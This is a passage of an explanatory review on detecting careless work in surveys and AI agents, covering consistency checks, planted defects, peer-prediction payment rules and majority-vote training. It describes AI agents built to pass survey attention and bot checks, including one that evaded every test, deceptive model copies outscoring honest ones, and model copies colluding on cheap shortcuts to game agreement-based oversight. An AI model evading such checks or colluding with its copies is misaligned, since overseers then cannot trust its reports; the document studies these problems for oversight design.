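| Antonyms | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.74 / 0.90 |
| Even–odd consistency, averaged over random splits | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.93 | 0.81 / 0.93 |
| Average response time | 0.68 / 0.87 | chance / 0.85 | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.92 |
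| Longest run of identical answers | chance / 0.64 | chance / chance | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.59 / 0.69 |
| Direct test | 0.66 / 0.76 (3 bogus items) | 0.62 / 0.83 (3 bogus items) | 0.89 / 0.98 (8 bogus items) | 0.75 / 0.84 (8 instructed answers) |

The three consistency measures did better than chance every time. Response time, a rough measure of effort, worked well when people rushed the whole questionnaire but poorly when they rushed only the end.

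Consistency checks were worse at detecting fully careless conscripts than fully careless Prolific workers, perhaps because the conscripts tried to hide their carelessness. They had been told to finish quickly without being caught, whereas the Prolific workers had nothing to fear from being caught. But the conscripts also differed from the Prolific workers in age and sex, and they were rating someone else, so the comparison can't show why detection was worse.

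A researcher removing careless answers also has to choose how many careful people to flag wrongly. In Study 2, a combination of 11 indirect measures caught 51% of the partly careless conscripts at a false-alarm rate of 5%, while the three bogus items caught 12%. Being flagged by the combination divides the odds that someone was careful by about ten (a likelihood ratio of 0.51/0.05), and not being flagged only about doubles them (0.95/0.49).

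Even this combination can wrongly flag many careful people. If 100 of 1,000 respondents are partly careless, it will catch 51 of them but also flag 45 of the 900 careful respondents, so nearly half of those flagged will have been careful.

The 51% is probably somewhat too high. The researchers used a statistical model to weight the 11 measures, and apparently scored it on the same answers they used to fit it. In Study 4, a similar combination of 12 measures detected every partly careless person with no false alarms, although the best single measure had an AUC of only 0.88. A combination fitted to one group of people would be unlikely to do as well on another.

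These people were also only pretending to be careless, and Goldammer and colleagues accept that instructed carelessness may only partly resemble the real kind. Computer-simulated carelessness could be even less realistic. They cite an earlier experiment in which consistency measures and other indirect measures detected random, computer-generated answers much better than careless answers from people. A test of AI agents that simulates careless runs by adding random mistakes to careful ones could similarly overstate how well consistency checks detect real carelessness.

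### Careless answers that match too well

Someone who ticks "agree" 20 times in a row is probably not reading the questions, but their answers will match perfectly. Survey researchers therefore look for long runs of identical answers, as well as for low correlations between answers to questions that mean nearly the same thing.

The usual consistency measures can fail on people who keep giving the same answer. In Study 1, Goldammer and colleagues could not calculate the antonym correlation for three careless conscripts, because a correlation needs variation on both sides of the pairs and each of them had given the same answer to every question on one side.

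As the table shows, long runs were a weak sign of carelessness. They are easy to spot, so anyone trying to avoid detection will break them up, as the conscripts had reason to do. A careful person may also agree with many statements in a row, especially when every statement about a trait is worded in the same direction, as in Study 2.

Reversed statements help expose uniform answers, since nobody can sensibly agree both that they talk a lot and that they are usually quiet. Ertuna and colleagues gave a questionnaire about sustainable development to 1,112 Turkish students. One item told them to choose "Neutral", and 126 students, or 11.33%, chose something else. Checks for long runs of identical answers and for even–odd consistency broadly matched that classification. Six of the 36 real questions were reversed, and all six were among the ten that carelessness distorted most. The differences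 between careless and attentive students fitted a general tendency to agree, so the careless answers were not just random. Putting opposite questions to separate runs of an AI agent guards against the same tendency.

Another measure in Goldammer's experiments resembles a resampling check more closely. It correlates each person's answers with the sample's average answers, and in Study 4 it detected fully careless answers with an AUC of 0.94. But if most of the sample is careless, the average reflects careless answers, and the measure may flag the careful people instead. A resampling check can fail in the same way when most of an agent's runs are careless.

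### When software answers the survey

These measures depend on people finding it hard to give coherent answers without reading the questions. This is much less true of language models. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answered surveys by itself. It gave coherent, plausible answers and passed his attention checks. He concluded that survey researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a person.

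*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed the existing safeguards to catch people who were inattentive or had misunderstood, not software that adapts to the test. An AI agent's survey answers have no evidence behind them, since they describe nobody's actual opinions, but they can still agree with each other, particularly if the agent can look back at its earlier answers.

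Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood and others with similar warnings overstate their case and confuse several risks. They posted their reply as a preprint after the journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected it, and one of them works for Prolific. The dispute affects how far researchers can trust online surveys, but a single working agent is enough to show that coherent answers don't require a human respondent.

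Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how common AI agents might be among survey respondents. They tried 12 detection tests on three commercial AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests distinguished the agents from the people well. The best one looked for suspiciously fast or uniform keystrokes, very few keystrokes, or unusual pasting. Others used instructions in transparent text that only software would read, or questions that reveal abilities few people have. Every commercial agent with a basic prompt failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 2.4% of the people.

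Across seven survey platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% at Prolific to 41.0% at a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate was not significantly higher than the rate for people tested in person. Some of the failures may have come from people who pasted text or looked up answers.

None of the five successful tests relied on whether the answers were consistent. The typing test recorded how the answers were produced, much as a log of tool calls records which contracts an agent opened. But Zhang and colleagues were trying to tell software from people, so their results don't show whether typing or any other trace distinguishes careful from careless AI work.

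Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build agents that would escape detection. Six agents whose designers had not seen the survey were caught every time. A seventh, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them, was never caught. However, it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. The researchers therefore advise others to vary their tests and keep developing new ones.

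### Reasoning length and random error

AI researchers can vary how much work a model does before it answers, which makes it possible to test whether effort affects consistency. *The Hot Mess of AI* separates a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose 24 contracts renew automatically, and two runs report 20 and 22. Their average is 21, so the bias is 3 and its square is 9. Each answer is one away from the average, so the variance is 1. The squared bias and the variance add up to 10, which is also the average of the two squared errors, 16 and 4.

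The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 1/10 in this example. A model that always made the same mistake would score 0, and one whose mistakes were entirely inconsistent would score 1. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that compares probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.

The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen 3. The tasks included science questions and software repair. When a model reasoned for longer or took more actions on a question, a larger share of its error was random. Difficulty could explain part of this, because models reason for longer about hard questions.

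To separate length from difficulty, the researchers compared runs on the same question. They split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more random. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions than usual.

But the researchers did not set the length of those runs. A model may have become confused, and the confusion may have caused both the length and the scatter. In a test closer to an experiment, the researchers gave models larger reasoning budgets, which let them reason for longer before answering. Accuracy improved, and the random share of error fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was far smaller than the difference between naturally short and long runs.

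The comparison of short and long runs is weak evidence against the idea that careless runs tend to disagree. If short runs are more often careless, their mistakes should vary more than those of long runs, but in this study they varied less. The evidence is weak because reasoning length measures effort rather than care.

### Variation in the resources agents use

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments behind Princeton's reliability measures in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA test and 26 customer service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions, with the temperature set to zero where the model allowed it.

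One of their measures, resource consistency, compares how much time, money or computing each run used. For every resource, they divide the standard deviation across runs by the average, and then calculate

resource consistency = exp(−average of those ratios)

The score is 1 when all runs use the same amount, and it falls towards 0 as they differ. If four runs use 80,000 tokens each and a fifth uses 11,000, the average is 66,200 and the standard deviation is 27,600. The ratio is 0.42, which gives a score of about 0.66. That score would give an overseer good reason to look at the fifth run. But if all five runs had stopped after 11,000 tokens, the score would be 1.

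The measure of outcome consistency has the same property. If p is the share of runs that succeed, a task scores (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures, while four successes and one failure score 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way to separate reliability from ability.

Princeton researchers found that agents' use of tokens and computing varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA, and that for most models it varied more on harder tasks. An agent can therefore put very different amounts of work into the same job for no reason the overseer can see. Some of the variation may be useful, for example if an agent notices a problem during one run and investigates it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to the larger models having more ways to solve a task. So an overseer who chose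 the most consistent model could end up with a less capable one.

The researchers also deliberately made tools time out or return errors with a probability of 20%, and most models still succeeded about as often as before. This tested whether agents could recover from obvious faults, which a careless agent may do easily while still overlooking a clause on the last page of a contract. A wider survey, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), does not include care among the six qualities it says developers should measure. It lists consistency, robustness, predictability, safety, the ability to recover from errors, and the ability to remain under control.

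### Planting defects to find out which runs were careful

None of these AI studies labelled agents' runs as careful or careless and then tested whether consistency could distinguish them. The *Hot Mess* study varied reasoning budgets and the Princeton study measured resources, but neither shows whether an agent read what it needed to. So there is no equivalent for AI agents of the 0.94 for synonym consistency.

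OverclaimBench already has planted defects, a record of which files reached the model, and repeated runs of each job, which is much of what such a test would need. Data of this kind could show whether runs in which the model read every file also agreed with each other more often.

A planted defect works like a bogus item, since the overseer knows what a careful worker should find. For the 80 contracts, the overseer could copy the folder and, in the copy, add a renewal clause to four files that lack one. The clauses should not contain the word "renew", which a simple search would find, and each could have an unusual notice period, such as 47 days. The overseer should also spread them through the whole folder, because partly careless people in Goldammer's experiments began well and then stopped trying, and an agent that does the same would find every defect placed near the beginning.

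One defect is not enough to label a run. In OverclaimBench, agents reported a defect only 83.2% of the time even when they had seen all the evidence for it, so a run that read every file could easily miss one. The overseer might call a run careful if it reports at least three of the four planted clauses. If misses are independent, a run that reads everything and reports each clause 83.2% of the time will pass about 87% of the time. A run that opens 16 of the 80 files at random will pass only about 2% of the time, even if it reports every planted clause in those files.

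Suppose the overseer does this for 100 jobs and runs the agent five times on each. For simplicity, assume that the five runs of a job either all pass or all fail.

| Label from the planted clauses | Jobs | Runs agree on the other 76 contracts | Share that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Careless | 40 | 30 | 75% |

The runs agree in 84 of the 100 jobs, but 30 of those 84 were careless, so agreement raises the probability of care only from 60% to 64%. The AUC is 0.575, barely better than chance and far below the survey results. The overseer would need more jobs to be sure of this, because the 75% agreement rate among careless jobs comes from only 40 jobs and could easily be off by 13 percentage points in either direction.

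The agreement figures must be calculated without the four altered contracts, because the overseer used those contracts to decide which runs were careful, and agreement on them is therefore not independent of the label. Including them could distort the comparison in either direction, since two careful runs may each miss a different clause, while careless runs that miss all four agree perfectly.

Labels based on planted clauses can also be wrong. An agent may spot the clauses because their style differs from the rest of the contract, or a broader search may find all four without any further reading. The tool log provides a check on the label, since a run that found all four clauses but opened only six of the 80 files was not careful about the other 74.

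The overseer could vary care on purpose, as the survey researchers did, by randomly limiting some runs to 16 files and letting the others open all 80. The planted clauses would then show whether the limit had the intended effect, which is worth checking after what happened in Study 3. But an agent stopped after 16 files may behave differently from one that chooses to stop there, much as people who pretend to be careless may differ from people who are. Alternatively, the overseer could leave every run alone and use the planted clauses to label each one as careful or careless. The carelessness would then be genuine, but it may occur mostly in the harder folders, where careful runs also disagree more. The overseer should therefore compare careful and careless runs of the same folder.

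## What agents gain when agreement is rewarded

The people and agents in the tests above mostly had nothing to gain by agreeing. If an overseer rewards agreement or trains for it, agents may find an easier way to agree than doing the work. Researchers have studied this problem in people since at least 2005 under the name peer prediction, which means paying people according to how their reports relate to other people's reports. The method suits cases where the truth is impossible or too expensive to establish, such as students grading one another's essays, crowd workers labelling images and customers rating products.

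### Paying for reports that nobody can check

The simplest payment rule, called output agreement, pays 1 if two people give the same answer about the same item and nothing otherwise. This rule can punish an honest person with an unusual opinion. Suppose a company asks several people to read renewal clauses and say whether each is unfair. Readers find 20% of the clauses unfair but often disagree about which ones. When one reader finds a clause unfair, another agrees only 40% of the time. A reader who finds a clause unfair therefore earns more on average by calling it fair, because an honest second reader will say "fair" 60% of the time.

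The original peer-prediction method avoids this by treating each report as a forecast of someone else's report. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, explain how it works. In the example, "unfair" would count as a 40% forecast that another reader will say "unfair", and "fair" would count as a 15% forecast, since that is the chance when the first reader finds the clause fair. The company then scores the forecast with a formula that pays most, on average, for stating the true probability. With one such formula, the Brier scoring rule, the payments are:

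| Report | Payment if the other reader says "unfair" | Payment if the other reader says "fair" |
|---|---|---|
| "Unfair" (40% forecast) | 0.280 | 0.680 |
| "Fair" (15% forecast) | −0.445 | 0.955 |

A reader who finds the clause unfair has an expected reward of 0.52 for saying so (0.4 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.68) and 0.395 for calling it fair. A reader who finds it fair also does better by being honest, with an expected reward of 0.745 instead of 0.62.

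Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. But saying "fair" without reading anything is also an equilibrium. If everyone does it, each person earns 0.955, and anyone who switched to "unfair" would earn 0.68. Honest readers earn only 0.70 on average, and they also have to read the clauses.

For questions with two possible answers, Kong and colleagues found a way to adjust the payments so that honesty generally pays more than any other equilibrium. Their method works only if whoever sets the payments knows the probabilities in advance and each person has only one observation to report.

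*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) describes a further weakness of output agreement. People usually notice more than they can report. A grader might form a detailed impression of an essay's quality but have to choose between "high" and "low". Suppose the average essay scores 0, and the teacher asks for "high" whenever the impression is above 0.1. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should say "high". But impressions are partly noise, and another grader's impression of the same essay has only about a 48% chance of being above 0.1, so "low" is more likely to match. Once graders with impressions just above 0.1 start saying "low", the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13, and graders just above that have the same reason to switch. In the model, the threshold keeps rising until everyone says "low" about every essay.

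### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) designed a payment rule to make such uniform answers worthless. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, each worker judges several items, and each item has two possible answers. The payment for one item is

reward = A − B

A is 1 if the worker's answer matches another worker's answer on that item, and 0 if it doesn't. B is the agreement expected by chance, estimated from other items. If f is the share of "yes" answers the first worker gave on other items, and g is the same share for the second worker, then

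B = f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g)

The two shares come from different sets of items, so that genuine agreement about an item doesn't count as chance.

Suppose half of a company's contracts contain an automatic-renewal clause, and two careful readers match on 85% of them. Each says "yes" about half the time, so B is 0.5 and the average reward is 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35. If both say "yes" to everything, they always match, but B is 1, so they earn nothing. If both toss coins, their match rate is about equal to B, so their rewards average zero.

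In this model, a worker who makes no effort is right half the time, and one who makes an effort is right more often. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that making a full effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays workers more. In one other equilibrium, which pays the same, everybody works hard and then reports the opposite of what they found, but workers are unlikely to settle on it. The proof requires that workers can't tell the items apart before working on them and that the payments are large enough to cover the cost of effort. If reading a contract costs the equivalent of 0.2, the reward of 0.35 is enough. If it costs 0.5, the company would have to raise the payments by at least 43%.

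One bad equilibrium remains, in which everyone guesses. A single careful worker among guessers matches them no more often than chance, so the effort earns nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh showed that occasional comparison with a trusted person who reports honestly removes this equilibrium, however rare the comparison, but the company must pay more when comparisons are rarer. If one contract in ten is compared with the trusted person's work, and a careful worker earns 0.35 on average from each comparison, effort earns 0.035 per contract. The payments would have to be almost six times as large to cover a cost of 0.2.

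Subtracting chance agreement also helps against the drift that Frongillo and colleagues found. Under certain conditions, the threshold settles at one level and uniform answers become unstable. But in many cases there is only one such level, and the overseer can't choose it. A company that wanted its readers to flag every slightly doubtful clause might find that the payments led them to apply a different standard.

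### A free signal that everyone can see

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that a worker who makes no effort has no information about the item. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016), which extends the approach to items of different kinds, similarly assumes that such a worker knows only the type of task. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that this is unrealistic. A student who glances at an essay can see its length, how neatly it is laid out and whether it has many grammatical mistakes. Graders can use these features to agree because everybody can see them, even though they may be a poor guide to quality.

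Gao and colleagues therefore give each person two signals, or pieces of information, about the item. One is informative and requires effort to obtain. The other requires none, and in their simplest case it is the same for everyone and unrelated to the item's quality.

For the contracts, the free signal could be the title. Suppose half of the titles contain the word "subscription", and this has nothing to do with whether the contract renews automatically. The company pays 1 for a match. Reading costs 0.2, and two careful readers match 85% of the time. Two people who say "yes" to every "subscription" title always match. A reader and a person who uses the title match half the time. After subtracting the cost of reading, the first person earns:

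| First person | If the other person reads | If the other person uses the title |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Uses the title | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If both people read, neither gains by switching to the title, because 0.65 is more than 0.50. If both use the title, neither gains by switching to reading, because 1.00 is more than 0.30. Both outcomes are equilibria, but each person earns 1.00 when both use the title and only 0.65 when both read. A person who is unsure what the other will do does better by reading only if the other is at least 82% likely to read.

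Subtracting chance agreement doesn't solve this. The titles vary from contract to contract, so people who answer from the title say "yes" only half the time, and B is 0.5, just as it is for careful readers. Two people who use the title each earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while two readers each earn 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15. The correction removes the reward for giving the same answer about every contract, but people can still earn a reward by following the same irrelevant clue.

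### Why a better formula doesn't help

Gao and colleagues then proved that this problem extends beyond a few badly designed rules. They considered all the rules they call universal, which calculate payments from people's reports alone, work for any group of three or more, and require no advance knowledge of how the signals are distributed. Nearly all the peer-prediction rules they found in the literature are universal.

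No universal rule can guarantee that honest reporting of the informative signal is the best equilibrium for everyone (Theorem 1). The proof works by swapping the two signals. Suppose a rule works for two patterns of reports, such as one in which people match 95% of the time and one in which they match 85% of the time. In some folder of contracts, careful reading will produce the 85% pattern and the titles will produce the 95% pattern. In another folder, the patterns will be reversed. If the rule rewards the 95% pattern more, everyone does better by using the titles in the first folder. If it rewards the 85% pattern more, everyone does better by using the titles in the second. If it rewards both equally, honest reading has no advantage in either folder.

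Theorem 2 includes the cost of effort and reaches a stronger conclusion. For every universal rule, there is some situation in which everyone would be better off if they all used the free signal instead of reading honestly. The proof needs only one pattern, in which the titles are vague and two people who rely on them match 85% of the time and each say "yes" half the time, just as careful readers do. Both kinds of report then have the same statistics, so any formula pays both groups the same on average. The careful readers end up worse off by the 0.2 per contract that they spent on reading.

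A person who received only the lists of answers would face the same difficulty, because the lists wouldn't show whether the answers came from reading the contracts or just the titles. Even knowing that careful readers match 85% of the time wouldn't help in this case. That figure would help if people using the titles matched every time, because the overseer could then treat perfect agreement as suspicious.

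The theorems show that a signal that takes no effort can pay more, not that it always does. If the titles were so unclear that people using them matched only 60% of the time, those people would earn 0.60 under output agreement, less than the 0.65 from reading. People also have to settle on the same shortcut. The experiments that Gao and colleagues cite had mixed results, as participants reported honestly in some studies and colluded on uninformative answers in another. Kong and colleagues describe an experiment on Mechanical Turk in which participants were honest more often when paid a flat fee than when paid through peer prediction. But the task took little effort, and nobody had told the participants that honesty was an equilibrium.

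Later in 2016, Kong and Schoenebeck, two of the researchers behind the adjusted payments, tried to rule out bad equilibria without knowing the probabilities in advance. In *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, they ask people for their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's. Their rule rewards individuals for agreeing but lowers everyone's pay when the group disagrees too little. Honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except those in which everyone relabels the answers, such as by saying "yes" for "no". They prove that no rule of this general kind can make honesty pay strictly more than relabelling in every case, because relabelled reports from one situation can look like honest reports from another. Their model still gives each person a single signal, so it doesn't deal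 with the titles.

### Rewarding matches with a trusted answer

A spot check distinguishes reading the item from using only its title because it compares the report with something outside the group. Gao and colleagues consider a simple version. With probability p, a trusted person examines the item and the worker earns a reward for matching that person's answer. Otherwise the worker receives a fixed payment regardless of the report.

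Suppose careful readers match the trusted answer 85% of the time, people who use the title match it 50% of the time, and a match earns 1. Reading earns 0.85p − 0.2 and the title earns 0.5p, plus the same fixed payment in both cases. Reading is at least as good when

p ≥ 0.2 / (0.85 − 0.50) = 0.2 / 0.35

which is about 57%. If the reward for a match is 4, the required share falls to 0.2/(4 × 0.35), or about 14%. The worker doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do, because other workers' reports don't affect the payment. Once p is above the threshold, careful reading is the best choice whatever the others do.

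The calculation also shows that shortcuts are hard to deter when they usually give the right answer. If the titles matched the trusted answer 80% of the time instead of 50%, reading would improve a worker's chances by only five percentage points. Even with a reward of 4, the company would have to check every contract to make reading worthwhile (0.2/(4 × 0.05) = 1). Spot checks reward correct answers, so they encourage care only to the extent that care makes an answer more likely to be correct.

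Gao and colleagues show in Theorem 3 that combining the two methods, by paying for agreement with other workers whenever nobody checks the item, can require more checking than spot checks alone. The theorem applies if, with no spot checks and no cost of effort, everyone using the best effortless strategy is an equilibrium that pays each person at least as much as honesty. The combined method then needs at least as many checks to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone as simple spot checks need to make honesty each person's best choice regardless of what the others do.

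This follows from the payoffs above. Suppose a match earns 1, whether it is with the trusted answer or another worker's. If everyone reads, each person earns 0.65 however often the company checks. If everyone uses the title, each earns 0.5 on a checked contract and 1 on an unchecked one, which averages 1 − 0.5p when the company checks a share p of contracts. Reading earns at least as much only when p is at least 70%.

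| Reward for a match | Checks needed with a fixed payment otherwise | Checks needed when workers also earn rewards for matching each other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 70% |
| 4 | 14% | 40% |

Raising the reward to 4 helps less in the combined method because it also makes matching on titles more lucrative.

Gao and colleagues showed that, under some further assumptions, every universal rule they knew of met the condition, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's. The free signal has to be equally likely to suggest each possible answer, and the reward for a spot check has to subtract chance agreement. For rules that also ask people to predict others' reports, the formula that scores the predictions must treat all answers alike. The comparison counts only the number of checks, not the size of the payments, which makes sense for grades or points but not for a company that pays in money.

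Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed naive random checking as very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate workers. Gao and colleagues reply by citing their own peer-grading system, which used teaching assistants as the trusted graders. They report that it worked well over three years of a large class.

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. It compares payment rules by the share of tasks an overseer would have to spot-check to motivate workers equally well. It cites earlier results by Zhang and Schoenebeck, in which workers competed for prizes and could choose any level of effort. Peer prediction was competitive with spot-checking 20% of the tasks when workers were already making a fairly high effort.

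That result and Theorem 3 concern different threats. Xu and colleagues assume that workers honestly report what they observe, and ask what one worker would gain by slightly changing their effort while the others carry on as before. Peer prediction may be good at keeping a careful group careful under those conditions. Gao and colleagues ask what happens if the whole group can switch to something easier, which Xu and colleagues' model doesn't allow.

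### Copies of one model

Switching to matching on titles is easier for copies of one model than for people, who have to communicate or guess that others will notice the same word. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that workers don't know whose reports the company will compare with theirs, and so can't collude. Keeping copies of a model apart is a much weaker safeguard, because they have the same training and usually the same prompt. Their errors are therefore correlated, and they may all rely on the title without communicating. A copy that can reason about the reward can also predict what the others will do from its own inclination.

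The fact that careful work is an equilibrium also protects it less when training changes the agents. A person who considers relying on the title instead of reading can expect the others to keep reading, but a reinforcement learning update that makes one run more likely to rely on the title does the same to every later run of the same model.

Whether training strengthens reading or the shortcut still depends on how many runs read the contracts at the start. Suppose an algorithm scores each run by whether it matches another run, using the payoffs in the table above. If 90% of runs read the contracts, a run that reads scores about 0.62 on average and one that uses the title scores 0.55, so training strengthens reading. If only 70% read, the scores are about 0.55 and 0.65, so training strengthens the shortcut. The tipping point is 82%, the same as for two people, but here training can move the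 model further in whichever direction it starts.

The 0.2 deducted for the effort of reading has no exact counterpart in a model, which doesn't get bored or tired, though a developer might create one by penalising long runs to save money. Even without the deduction, using the title would produce more reliable agreement. Each run would earn 1 if they all used the title and 0.85 if they all read the paper. Reading would score higher only if at least 59% of the other runs also read it.

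Simple spot checks don't have this tipping point, because a run that uses the title matches the trusted answer half the time no matter how many other runs do the same. The thresholds of 57% and 14% therefore apply to copies of a model as well as to people, provided the copies can't tell which contracts the overseer will check.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction both to evaluate language models and to train them. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, often much smaller, acts as a scorer. It estimates how probable one participant's answer is, first without and then with another participant's answer to refer to. The second participant's score is

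log P(first answer, given the second answer) − log P(first answer)

A participant therefore scores well if its answer makes the other answers easier to predict. As in Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the subtraction removes whatever the scorer could have predicted anyway.

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with higher peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the scorer had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model it scored.

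The scores were a weaker guide to whether a particular answer was correct. With the best scorer, their correlation with correctness was 0.19. The correlation was 0.15 for the best version of a consistency-based method and 0.24 when a model with 7 billion parameters judged the answers directly. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low. When Qiu and colleagues averaged the scores by subject, the correlation with accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics but close to zero for the humanities.

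Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that with large and varied groups this remains approximately true even if the models start with different beliefs. Their theorems don't cover collusion, which they leave as an open problem after some first experiments. In one experiment, they used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and instructed some of them to deceive. With Mistral 7B as the scorer, honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were. A scorer with 360 million parameters still favoured honesty when two copies were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were.

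Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the method simply rewards similarity to the majority. They used participants from different model families and, separately, equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. In both cases, small scorers still detected deception in much stronger models. This result is encouraging for mixed groups, but an overseer who runs one agent five times has a group of near-identical participants.

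The experiments tested deception, not a shared shortcut, but we can use the scoring formula to estimate how a shortcut would score. Suppose the scorer initially gives each contract a 50% chance of a "yes". If careful readers match 85% of the time, one reader's answer raises the other's score by 0.27 on average. If both participants use the title, one answer reveals the other completely, and the gain is log 2, or 0.69, so the shortcut again scores higher.

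The result changes if the scorer has the titles and accounts for participants using them. It can then predict each title-based answer before seeing any reports, so a second such answer adds no information and earns zero, while careful reading still earns 0.27. Gao and colleagues' theorems don't apply here because the payment no longer depends only on the reports. But this method works only for shortcuts that the scorer accounts for. If every copy judged contracts by the supplier's name and the scorer didn't account for this, the copies would again earn up to 0.69 for agreeing with each other.

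## Training on majority agreement

Qiu and colleagues used a separate model to score the answers. A developer can also train a model on agreement without one, by having it answer each question several times and rewarding the runs that give the most common answer. This is a majority-vote reward. One round of training has five steps:

1. The software takes a batch of questions that have no answer key.
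2. The model answers each question several times, for example 16.
3. The software uses the most common answer to each question as the label.
4. Each run earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the rewarded ones more probable.

The adjusted model then answers the next batch, so each new set of labels comes from a model trained on the earlier ones.

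For the last step, most of the studies below used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each run with the other runs on the same question. If 12 of 16 runs match the label, the average reward is 0.75. The matching runs are each 0.25 above the average and the other four are each 0.75 below it, so the algorithm makes the matching answer more probable and the other answers less probable. If all 16 runs match, every reward equals the average, and the question no longer changes the model, even if the answer is wrong.

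In 2025 Zuo and colleagues used this reward in a method called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). The name refers to training a model on the same questions it has to answer, which is possible because nobody needs to know the answers in advance.

### Why the most common answer tends to take over

A majority-vote reward favours the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a single question, training on this reward moves the probability of the model's initially most likely answer towards 1. The model therefore becomes reliably right on that question if that answer is correct, and reliably wrong if it isn't.

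Training on majority agreement makes an answer that leads early more likely to lead later. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. In a vote over 15 runs, the first answer has about a 79% chance of winning. If training raises the first answer's share to 70%, its chance of winning rises to about 95%, and at 80% it is more than 99%.

The proof treats the model as a table with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, whereas a real model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, affect its answers to all questions. The proof also replaces the random steps of training with a smooth average path, and assumes that any penalty for moving away from the original model is small. Shared parameters and random steps both matter in practice.

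### A worked example

Suppose a model answers each of 70 easy questions correctly 70% of the time and each of 30 hard questions correctly 30% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. On each hard question, it gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. No two runs give the same wrong answer otherwise.

If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, it will be right on the 70 easy questions and wrong on the 30 hard ones, raising its accuracy to 70%.

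| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single run | 58% | 70% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote over many runs | 70% | 70% |
| Questions on which three runs agree | about 27 | 100 |
| Wrong answers among those | about 2 | 30 |
| Accuracy when three runs agree | 93% | 70% |

Before training, an overseer who accepted only unanimous answers would have accepted about 27 of the 100, nearly all of them right, and sent the other 73 questions to a person. After training, the same overseer would accept all 100 answers, 30 of which are wrong. The model has improved, but agreement no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of agreement is 1, as it was when careful and careless jobs agreed equally often.

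### Gains beyond the original majority

In this example, a single run after training is only as accurate as a majority vote was before it, but TTRL has done better. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a TTRL result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The majority answer of 64 runs was right on 66.4% of the problems before training and 85.2% after. Even a single run of the trained model was more accurate, on average, than the majority vote before training. Many leading answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right, which the proposition rules out for a question trained in isolation.

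In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated TTRL with Qwen2.5-7B on three mathematics tests. For comparison, they trained the model with the true answers as labels.

| Test | Accuracy before training | After TTRL | After training with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

TTRL nearly tripled the score on AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems. Training on the true answers raised the score much further, but this comparison overstates their benefit because the model trained on the test questions and could memorise the answers.

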